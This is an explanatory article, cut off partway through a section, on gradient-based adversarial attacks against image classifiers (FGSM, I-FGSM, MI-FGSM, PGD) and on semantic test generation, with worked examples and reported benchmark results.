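# Gradient-based adversarial examples and semantically meaningful test generation for neural networks

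## What is generated and what counts as a failure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "hermit crab". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights using labelled pictures. Developers usually test a trained network on labelled pictures kept out of training and report the share it gets right. That share is a fair guide to how the network will do on more pictures from the same source, but a poor guide to how it will do on pictures taken in fog or tampered with.

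Researchers generate new pictures and look for ones that the network gets wrong. One method makes small, computed changes to the pixels of an existing picture, and the failures it finds are called gradient-based adversarial examples. The other method uses a program called a semantic test generator to change features that a person could name, such as the shape of an object, the background or the weather. Most of the evidence on both methods concerns image classifiers, and the results may not carry over to text, sound or software.

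Here, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong, without changing the input's correct label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013, usually cited by its 2014 conference date) reported such examples in deep networks and named them. Attacks on simpler learned systems are older. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes early work on spam filters and a gradient-based attack by Biggio and colleagues.

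### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

An image x is a list of pixel values between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The classifier f maps x to a list of confidences f(x), one for each class, that add up to 1. Its prediction, f_pred(x), is the class with the highest confidence.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on one labelled image. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that confidence is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly.

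An attacker also uses gradients, but holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value. Suppose an image has only three pixels and its input gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Brightening the second lowers the loss, so an attacker would darken it. These estimates hold only for small changes because the network's response is nonlinear. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), takes one such step, and its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many.

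The direction of a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, yet the network still classified about half correctly. Changes computed to cause errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

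### Measuring the size of a change

To keep a change small, an attacker needs to measure it, usually with a norm, which reduces a list of pixel changes to one number. For example, if a three-pixel image changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), the change is p = (0.1, 0, −0.2).

- The L∞ norm, written ‖p‖∞, is the largest change to any one pixel value, ignoring its sign. Here it is 0.2.
- The L2 norm, written ‖p‖₂, is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them and take the square root. Here it is √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04), or about 0.22.

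Some work also uses L0, which counts how many pixels changed at all (two, in this case).

Which of two changes to a real image is larger can depend on the norm. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 under both norms. The first change is therefore smaller in L∞ but larger in L2.

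The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a test allows, usually the most that any one pixel value may change. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a specified attack with that budget. Readers can interpret a robust accuracy figure only if they know the attack, the budget and the norm used to measure the change.

### The oracle problem

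A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right. Software engineers call the latter a test oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) traces to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for an unlabelled input. An ordinary program may come with a specification that defines the correct output. For example, a square-root routine is right if its answer squared equals the input. Nobody can write such a rule for "this picture shows a goldfinch". *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) observes that anyone with direct access to the correct labels would not need to train a classifier. The international guidelines on testing AI-based systems from ISO/IEC (2020) name the oracle problem as the main challenge in the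 field.

People can act as the oracle, but having them label every generated image is slow and expensive. Testers therefore usually start from a seed, an image x whose correct label y is known. The tester changes the seed in a way that should not change the correct label, assumes that y still applies, and counts any different prediction as a failure. Software testers call this strategy metamorphic testing, in which a known relationship between correct outputs (here, that the two images should get the same label) replaces the missing specification. An untargeted test accepts any wrong label, while a targeted test requires a particular one, as when Szegedy and colleagues made a well-known network label a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches.

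The test result depends on the assumption that the changed image keeps the seed's label. If the change turned the image into something else, a model that alters its prediction may be correct, and the tester records a false alarm. The opposite error, passing a model that wrongly keeps its prediction, is easier to overlook. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST "3" into a "5" by changing only 20 pixels, and some models trained to resist small changes still classified it as a "3". A test that reuses the seed's label counts that answer as a pass. One of the models they examined was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under any change up to ε = 0.4 in L∞. On digits that an automated procedure had altered within that limit to change what people read, the model agreed with human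 labellers only 60% of the time.

### One form for both methods

Dunn and colleagues give a notation that covers pixel attacks and semantic generators alike. A new test input is

x_new = t(x, p)

where x is the seed, t is a rule for changing images and p is a set of adjustable numbers that control the change. A constraint on p marks out the changes that the tester trusts to keep the label. The test fails if p satisfies the constraint and f_pred(x_new) differs from y. Generating tests thus becomes a search for values of p, and the methods differ in what t does and in what the constraint limits.

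In a pixel attack, t simply adds p to the image, so p has one entry for every pixel value and the constraint is the budget ε. Compare this with the colour changes of Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They shift the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amounts and leave brightness, which carries most of the object's structure, as it was. Two numbers then describe the whole change. A red car that turns blue has moved a long way in L∞, well outside any small budget, but it is still a car. (Whether colour is safe to change depends on the task: a lemon shifted towards green may pass for a lime.)

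Dunn and colleagues' own generator uses a generative model, a network that produces images from random numbers and a requested label. The model produces the seed, and they then add p to the values passed between its internal layers. Some of these values control features such as an object's position or texture.

| Method | What t does | What p contains | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | Adds p to the image | One number per pixel value | ‖p‖∞ ≤ ε or ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε |
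| Colour shift | Moves all pixels equally in hue and saturation | Two numbers | Brightness stays fixed |
| Generative model | Produces the image again with p added inside the model | One number per adjusted internal value | ‖p‖₂ < ε, measured inside the model |

The symbol ε has different meanings in two rows of the table. It limits changes to pixels in one and changes to a generative model's internal values in the other. These limits have no common scale, so setting both to 0.1 does not make the comparison fair.

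The choice of t and its constraint also determines which faults a search can find. Dunn and colleagues point out that a pixel attack under an L∞ budget checks only whether the output stays the same when each pixel moves by up to ε. They give the example of a classifier that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. A test that exposes this fault directly has to change the sky, which takes more than a barely visible adjustment to each pixel. When tests can make such larger changes, no simple distance guarantees that the label still holds. In Dunn and colleagues' earlier experiments with human participants, about 80% of generated tests kept the label of the seed.

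### Close, valid, realistic, label-preserving

Writers on this subject often call a generated test "natural" or "semantically similar" without saying which of several properties they mean. Four of these properties need separate names.

A test is close to its seed if the distance between them is small under a stated norm. This distance only loosely matches how similar two images look to people. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the stronger claim that closeness in such a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the photograph by exactly the same L2 distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird in place.

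*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a test as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. Riccio and Tonella note that a neural network has no built-in check for validity. Traditional software can reject a negative number where it needs a positive one, but a classifier of animal pictures will return the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car.

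A realistic test could pass for an ordinary, unmodified input, but it may still be invalid, as the car photograph is for the animal classifier. Conversely, Riccio and Tonella remark that a digitally altered dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) measures something close to realism by asking people how modified an image looks and comparing their ratings with those for originals from the same source. The comparison matters because many pictures in ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, are themselves grainy or oddly lit. In the study, which had 346 participants, none of six attacks based on colour changes or generative models produced images that passed as unmodified.

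Finally, a test is label-preserving if its correct label is the same as its seed's. The "3" that became a "5" is close and valid but not label-preserving. A second photograph of the same goldfinch, taken from the other side, is far from the first in pixel distance but has the other three properties.

Of the four properties, only label preservation implies another, validity, and it does so only under some definitions of the label. Tramèr and colleagues model the correct label as the answer of an ideal labeller, who may also reply that an image cannot be labelled, so a test that keeps the label of a valid seed must also be valid. Fazlija and colleagues require only that the most common human answer stay the same. An image that splits annotators 40, 35 and 25 per cent among three classes could meet this weaker criterion, though few people would be confident about what it showed.

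### Two communities and two kinds of access

Security researchers and software testers both generate such inputs, but for different reasons. A security researcher assumes an opponent who will find the worst input the rules permit, so a single successful perturbation p within the budget is enough, however unlikely it is to arise by chance. A software tester wants failures that could occur in use. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) give the example of a fatal autopilot accident in lighting unlike that of the training data, and they assess naturalness separately from the number of faults a generator reveals. Riccio and Tonella consider direct pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because similar corruption is hard to observe in the real world unless a camera malfunctions.

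The small pixel budget has also been criticised on security grounds. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that much work on defences studies an abstract game not tied to a specific threat. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright check, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. That attacker has to preserve the content but doesn't need the video to stay close to the original. Another attacker may need only an input realistic enough not to arouse suspicion. Closeness becomes essential when somebody could compare the altered input with the original.

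The tester's or attacker's access to the model also matters. White-box access includes the model's weights and gradients, while black-box access is limited to its outputs, sometimes with a cap on the number of queries. Computing the input gradient directly requires white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box more broadly to include knowledge of the training data, and gives testing against worst-case adversaries as a main reason for assuming this much knowledge. Some test generators are white-box and others are black-box. Riccio and Tonella list the generator Sinvad as both, because it can guide its search using either the model's output probabilities or the activity of its internal neurons.

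## How gradient-sign attacks build a perturbation

An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most ε wants the combination of changes that raises the classifier's loss the most. There are too many combinations to try them all. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit could only go up or down by exactly ε, there would be 2^784. Gradient-sign attacks avoid this search by using the input gradient to choose a direction for every pixel at once.

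### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as if it changed in a straight line around the seed. Write L(x, y) for the loss on image x with label y, and g for the input gradient at x. For a small change p,

L(x + p, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁p₁ + g₂p₂ + … + gₙpₙ

The attacker cannot influence L(x, y), and each of the other terms involves only one pixel value, so the best choice for each pixel does not depend on the rest. Where gᵢ is positive, the largest allowed increase is best, so pᵢ = ε. Where gᵢ is negative, pᵢ = −ε. The sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero, puts this in one line:

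x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With the three-pixel gradient (2, −1, 0.5) from the previous section and ε = 0.01, the attack adds (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), for a predicted rise of 0.035. The attack must then set any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

The third pixel moves as far as the first, although it affects the loss only a quarter as much. This is because the L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under an L2 budget, the best step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which moves pixels with larger gradients further. For the same three pixels, this step is about (0.0087, −0.0044, 0.0022).

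FGSM needs only one gradient calculation per image, done by backpropagation, as in training. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the altered digits, but a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Much smaller changes can work on photographs. For one ImageNet picture, a change of about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record was enough to alter a well-known network's answer.

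### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier tells 3s from 7s by multiplying each of 784 pixel values by a weight and adding the products to get a score. A positive score means "7". Let every weight be either 0.02 or −0.02, and let ε be 0.1.

Moving one pixel by 0.1 changes the score by 0.002. But FGSM picks each pixel's direction according to the sign of its weight, so all 784 changes have the same sign and the score moves by 784 × 0.002, or about 1.57. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by √784 × 0.002, or about 0.06.

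Suppose the model converts scores to confidences with the logistic function. A "7" with a score of 1 then gets a confidence of 73%. FGSM lowers the score to −0.57 and the confidence to 36%, so the model's answer changes. Random changes of the same size per pixel would typically leave the confidence between 72% and 74%.

If the weights have average size m, the sign attack moves the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs. The effect of random signs grows only with √n. The sign attack is therefore about 28 times as effective on an MNIST digit, and about 390 times as effective on a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, which has 150,528 values. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite heavy random noise and still fail on a much smaller computed change.

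For a two-class linear model, FGSM finds exactly the perturbation that increases the loss most within the budget, because the signs of the gradient are the same at every image with a given label. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model on 3s and 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easy. When they moved a digit further along the sign direction, the network's score for each class changed in nearly straight segments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption more directly and found evidence against it. The networks it examined are made up of many linear pieces, and seeds and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces. The networks' response was also markedly less linear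 in the FGSM direction than in random directions. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), there is still no widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples. The paper proposes that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features interfere with one another and an attack can change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones.

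FGSM can work whichever explanation is right, because it only requires the gradient at the seed to predict reasonably well how the loss changes over a distance of ε. This prediction is often poor for larger values of ε.

### Many small steps: I-FGSM

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this as the basic iterative method, now usually called I-FGSM. It works as follows:

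1. Start from the seed, so that x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, xₜ.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each pixel value so that it stays within ε of the seed and within the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds, T.

As a formula, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))}

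where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image. If the seed's pixel has the value xᵢ and the step proposes the value v, the clipped value is

min{1, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, v}}

For example, let ε = 0.1. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and a step would take it to 0.62, clipping returns it to 0.60. If it starts at 0.95 and a step would take it to 1.03, clipping returns it to 1, the maximum pixel value. The ε limit is measured from the seed, so the total change cannot exceed ε however many steps are taken.

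A problem with only two pixels shows what the extra gradient calculations achieve. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, let the budget be 1, and let the loss be

L = a + 0.2b − ab

The gradient of the loss is (1 − b, 0.2 − a). At the starting point (0, 0) this is (1, 0.2), so both signs are positive and FGSM moves in one step to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.2 there, but it leaves out the term −ab, and the true loss is only 0.2. Raising b increases the loss only while a is below 0.2. An attack that recomputes the gradient can start lowering b once a passes 0.2. The table shows I-FGSM with steps of 0.25.

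| Step | Signs for a and b | Position (a, b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | +, + | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.24 |
| 2 | +, − | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| 3 | +, − | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.89 |
| 4 | +, − | (1, −0.5) | 1.40 |
| 5 | +, − | (1, −0.75) | 1.60 |
| 6 | +, − | (1, −1) | 1.80 |

From step 5 onwards, clipping holds a at 1 while b keeps falling. The final loss of 1.8 is the highest possible within the budget.

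Some versions of I-FGSM set α to ε/T and skip clipping to the budget, since T steps of that size cannot exceed it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that clipping is necessary when the step size is not restricted in this way. With steps of ε/T, however, a pixel that takes even one step in the wrong direction can no longer reach the opposite edge. In the two-pixel problem, six steps of 1/6 end at (1, −1/3) with a loss of 1.27.

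Another weakness of fixed sign steps is that they move a pixel by α whether its gradient is 2 or 0.002. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes this as ordinary gradient ascent with a separate step size of α/|gᵢ| for each pixel, where gᵢ is that pixel's gradient. Near a peak the gradient approaches zero, so this step size grows without limit just when smaller steps would be useful, and the attack jumps back and forth. The paper instead shrinks each pixel's step size as the attack proceeds.

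### Choosing the wrong answer

FGSM and I-FGSM as described so far are untargeted, so any wrong label will do. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them alike, and an attack that turns one breed of sled dog into another reveals little. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version. It first finds the class that the network considers least likely for the original image, y_LL, and then makes that class more likely:

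xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y_LL))}

Unlike I-FGSM, this method computes the loss with the target label instead of the correct one, and it subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it because the attacker wants this loss to fall. For a well-trained network, the least likely class is usually very different from the correct one, so a successful attack might make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane. The attacker can target any other class by replacing y_LL with that class's label.

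### The first large comparison, on screen and on paper

Kurakin and colleagues compared the three attacks on Inception v3, then a modern image classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they tried budgets (ε) from 2 to 128. The iterative attacks used a step size of 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) rounds, which gives 5 rounds for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to let a pixel change by the full budget without requiring too much computation.

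FGSM halved the share of images that the network labelled correctly even at the smallest budget. Accuracy then changed little until ε = 32, after which it slowly fell to almost zero at ε = 128. By then the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too, so those last errors are weak evidence about the network. I-FGSM caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48, but larger budgets did not make it more effective. The least-likely-class attack made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets. The iterative attacks also made finer changes, which left the images' content intact at budgets where FGSM had begun to destroy it.

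The fineness of these perturbations was a disadvantage outside the computer. The researchers printed original and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the pictures automatically. They used normal indoor lighting and did not carefully control the angle or distance. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly after printing and photographing.

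They did this for 102 randomly chosen images per setting. They also ran a "prefiltered" version with 102 images on which the digital attack had already succeeded and the network was at least 80% confident. The results for ε = 16 were as follows.

| Attack | Accuracy before printing | Accuracy on photographs | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, prefiltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
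| I-FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on the original files but the weakest on photographs, while the camera barely affected FGSM. The network correctly classified between 71% and 80% of photographs of unaltered images. Prefiltering favoured the attacker for FGSM, as one would expect, but raised the destruction rate for the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb.

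Each setting had about a hundred images, and each attack used different ones, so small differences in the table mean little, but the reversal is large. It also appeared in a separate test of digital transformations on 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of those from the iterative attacks. None of the attacks accounted for the camera, so the experiment gives a lower bound on what a physical attacker could achieve.

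### Momentum and attacks that transfer

Adversarial examples built on one network often fool another, a property known as transferability. This makes black-box attacks possible, because an attacker can build the examples on a substitute network. But repeated steps tend to fit the perturbation closely to the network that supplied the gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare this to overfitting in training. They found that the more iterations I-FGSM ran, the less often its examples fooled other networks.

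Their variant, MI-FGSM, chooses each step from a running total of past gradients. The total m starts at zero, and each round updates it and then moves the image:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Dividing by it stops a round with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. μ controls how much of the previous total carries over to the next round. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, the value Dong and colleagues used, it adds up all the scaled gradients so far. If a pixel's scaled gradients over three rounds are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, I-FGSM raises the pixel's value, lowers it, then raises it again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so MI-FGSM raises the value each time.

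Dong and colleagues built adversarial examples on Inception v3 with ε = 16 out of 255, then tested them on that network and three others. They used 1,000 images that every network had classified correctly. The table gives the share of examples that caused an error.

| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
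| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

I-FGSM succeeded much more often than FGSM on the attacked network but less often on all the others. Adding momentum kept I-FGSM's perfect success rate on the attacked network and more than doubled its success rate on the others. Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive changes and found that momentum made their direction steadier. They think this helps the attack avoid small regions where only the attacked network makes a mistake. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, which is that steadier steps produce a larger overall change in L2 within the same L∞ budget, and larger changes may transfer better.

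Attacking several networks at once by averaging their scores helped further. Examples built this way on three networks fooled a fourth, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time. The method won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference.

Momentum does not always lead to a higher loss on the attacked network. In the two-pixel problem, the running total makes MI-FGSM raise b again at the second step, when I-FGSM is already lowering it. With μ = 1 and six steps of 0.25, MI-FGSM reaches only (1, −0.5), where the loss is 1.4.

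### Random starts and projection: PGD

I-FGSM always begins at the seed, so running it twice on the same network gives the same answer. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, begins at a random point within the budget. The attacker can run it many times and keep the result with the highest loss. (The name comes from optimisation, where the usual aim is to go down. An attacker goes up.)

In the two-pixel problem, the attack's result depends on its starting point. From (−0.9, 0.9), a step of 0.25 leads to (−0.65, 1) after clipping. The gradient there is (0, 0.85), so the next step leaves the first pixel unchanged, and clipping keeps the second at its limit. The attack stays at a loss of 0.2, although a run from (0, 0) reaches 1.8. Testing only the first start would therefore badly underestimate the loss possible within the budget.

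"Projected" means that when a step leaves the allowed region, the attack moves to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget the region is a box around the seed, and projection is the same per-pixel clipping that I-FGSM uses. Under an L2 budget the region is a ball, and if the total change p is longer than ε, the attack shrinks it to ε · p/‖p‖₂, which keeps its direction. Authors do not always use the names consistently, and some call the method PGD even when it starts from the seed.

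### Attack and training as one problem

PGD became the standard attack largely through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They described attacking a network and defending it as two halves of a single problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over allowed p of L(θ, x + p, y)]

Here θ is the network's weights, which now appear in the loss because they can change. The attacker's task is the inner problem of finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, while the trainer looks for weights that make even that loss low, which is the outer problem. FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD all approximate the inner maximum.

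Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples that are regenerated throughout training against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on original and altered images. This training cut their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size per pixel hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

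Mądry and colleagues used PGD to produce the training examples. In each round of training, they attacked the current network and then adjusted its weights to lower the loss on the resulting examples. Danskin's theorem implies that this adjustment also lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments.

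Networks trained with FGSM and a large perturbation budget learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, but had no resistance to PGD. A network can therefore score well against FGSM without being robust. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image the same label, although they could learn the task when trained on ordinary images.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The PGD-trained network kept 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. PGD training worked less well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 8/255, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network.

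In principle, the min-max formula guarantees that no allowed change can fool the network on an image if the inner maximum of the loss is low enough. In practice, an attack finds a high loss that may not be the highest, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. How close the two are depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem.

### Is PGD close to the best gradient attack?

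The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, so PGD could easily stop at a low one. To see how often it does, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the runs had not all found the same peak. In related measurements, the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped between them. There seemed to be many peaks of similar height.

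From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input (a "first-order" attack) would find significantly higher peaks in the loss than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, which promises security only against opponents with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist where gradient methods would rarely find them.

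*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) summarises the argument as showing that PGD reliably approximates the worst first-order attack, but the experiment shows only that PGD runs on ten images reach similar losses. They might also do so if they all failed in the same way. Runs with similar losses can also have different outcomes, because a small rise in loss may be enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the paper that reports the experiment, accuracy on MNIST was 93.2% after a single run of PGD and 89.3% after 20 longer runs.

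Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum of the loss in a polynomial number of steps. The proof covers a wide two-layer network with random weights and a small L2 perturbation budget. Random weights correspond to the start of adversarial training, so whether the result holds for a deep network after training remains open.

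A more direct test came when Mądry and colleagues published their two networks and invited people to break them. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Distributionally Adversarial Attack first topped both rankings. The Interval Attack then overtook it on MNIST, and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack did so on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues added MultiTargeted, which runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn. They also tuned plain PGD better and gave it far more restarts. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

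| Attack | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as listed in the public ranking | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Interval Attack | 88.42% | – |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary attack | – | 44.51% |
| PGD, tuned and with many restarts | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted combined with plain PGD | 88.36% | 44.03% |

The conjecture held up well for these two networks. A thorough run of plain PGD beat the specialised attacks on MNIST and came within half a percentage point of the best attack on CIFAR-10. But the listed PGD results had overstated robust accuracy by more than a percentage point for both networks.

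On CIFAR-10, extra restarts eventually stopped helping plain PGD, and Gowal and colleagues explain why with a simple example in which an image can move only left or right. Moving left leads to a wrong answer, while moving right brings a different wrong class closer but not close enough to change the prediction within the perturbation budget. The usual loss rises in both directions, so a run that starts on the right keeps moving right and fails. Targeting each wrong class separately avoids this failure. In a more extreme version of the example, almost every random start leads in the wrong direction.

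The result therefore depends on which loss the attack maximizes as well as how well it maximizes it. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by switching between loss functions within a single run. Two such combinations lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 and 1.39 percentage points more than the best single loss in each. This is evidence against the claim that PGD with one standard loss is enough. It is weaker evidence against the claim that gradient methods in general come close to the worst case, because these attacks still use only gradients.

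In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested the same two networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and measured nearly the same accuracies, 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10. One of the four, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so the conjecture does not cover it. It reduced accuracy on MNIST to 88.56%, lower than any gradient attack in the set did, but not as low as the thorough PGD run by Gowal and colleagues. PGD did far worse on some other defended networks, which Croce and Hein attribute partly to its fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a network is very confident.

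## Setting up the gradient attack as a baseline

Researchers who propose a new way of making networks fail compare it with an established method, called a baseline. For image classifiers, the baseline is usually a gradient-sign attack. In *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used I-FGSM as the baseline for comparing ten attacks designed to transfer between networks. Nothing in I-FGSM is designed to help it transfer, so they treat outperforming it as a sign that a new design works. However, I-FGSM is a weak baseline for transfer: in the 2017 experiments on momentum, its examples fooled other networks less often than those of the simpler FGSM.

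### Why gradient attacks serve as the baseline

Generating one FGSM example takes one gradient pass, which is a forward run through the network to get the loss and a backward run to get the gradient. ETSI, the European standards body, rates FGSM high for computational efficiency in *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), but low for the quality of its examples, which depends on how close they stay to the original. It rates I-FGSM and PGD together, giving them medium for quality and low for computational efficiency.

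Gradient attacks are also simple enough to reproduce from a written description. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave AI agents pseudocode for a security audit that included FGSM, but no working code. Two of the three AI models tested completed all 18 of their runs correctly. The audited systems predicted medical outcomes from patient records, so the result is weak evidence about images, but it does suggest that a written description of FGSM is hard to misread.

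Finally, each successful attack produces a concrete failure that anyone can verify by feeding the altered image to the network, seeing the wrong answer and checking that no pixel moved by more than ε. Random testing rarely produces such cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attack searches for it.

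### Why a weak attack flatters everyone

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure, because an attack can miss errors that exist within the budget.

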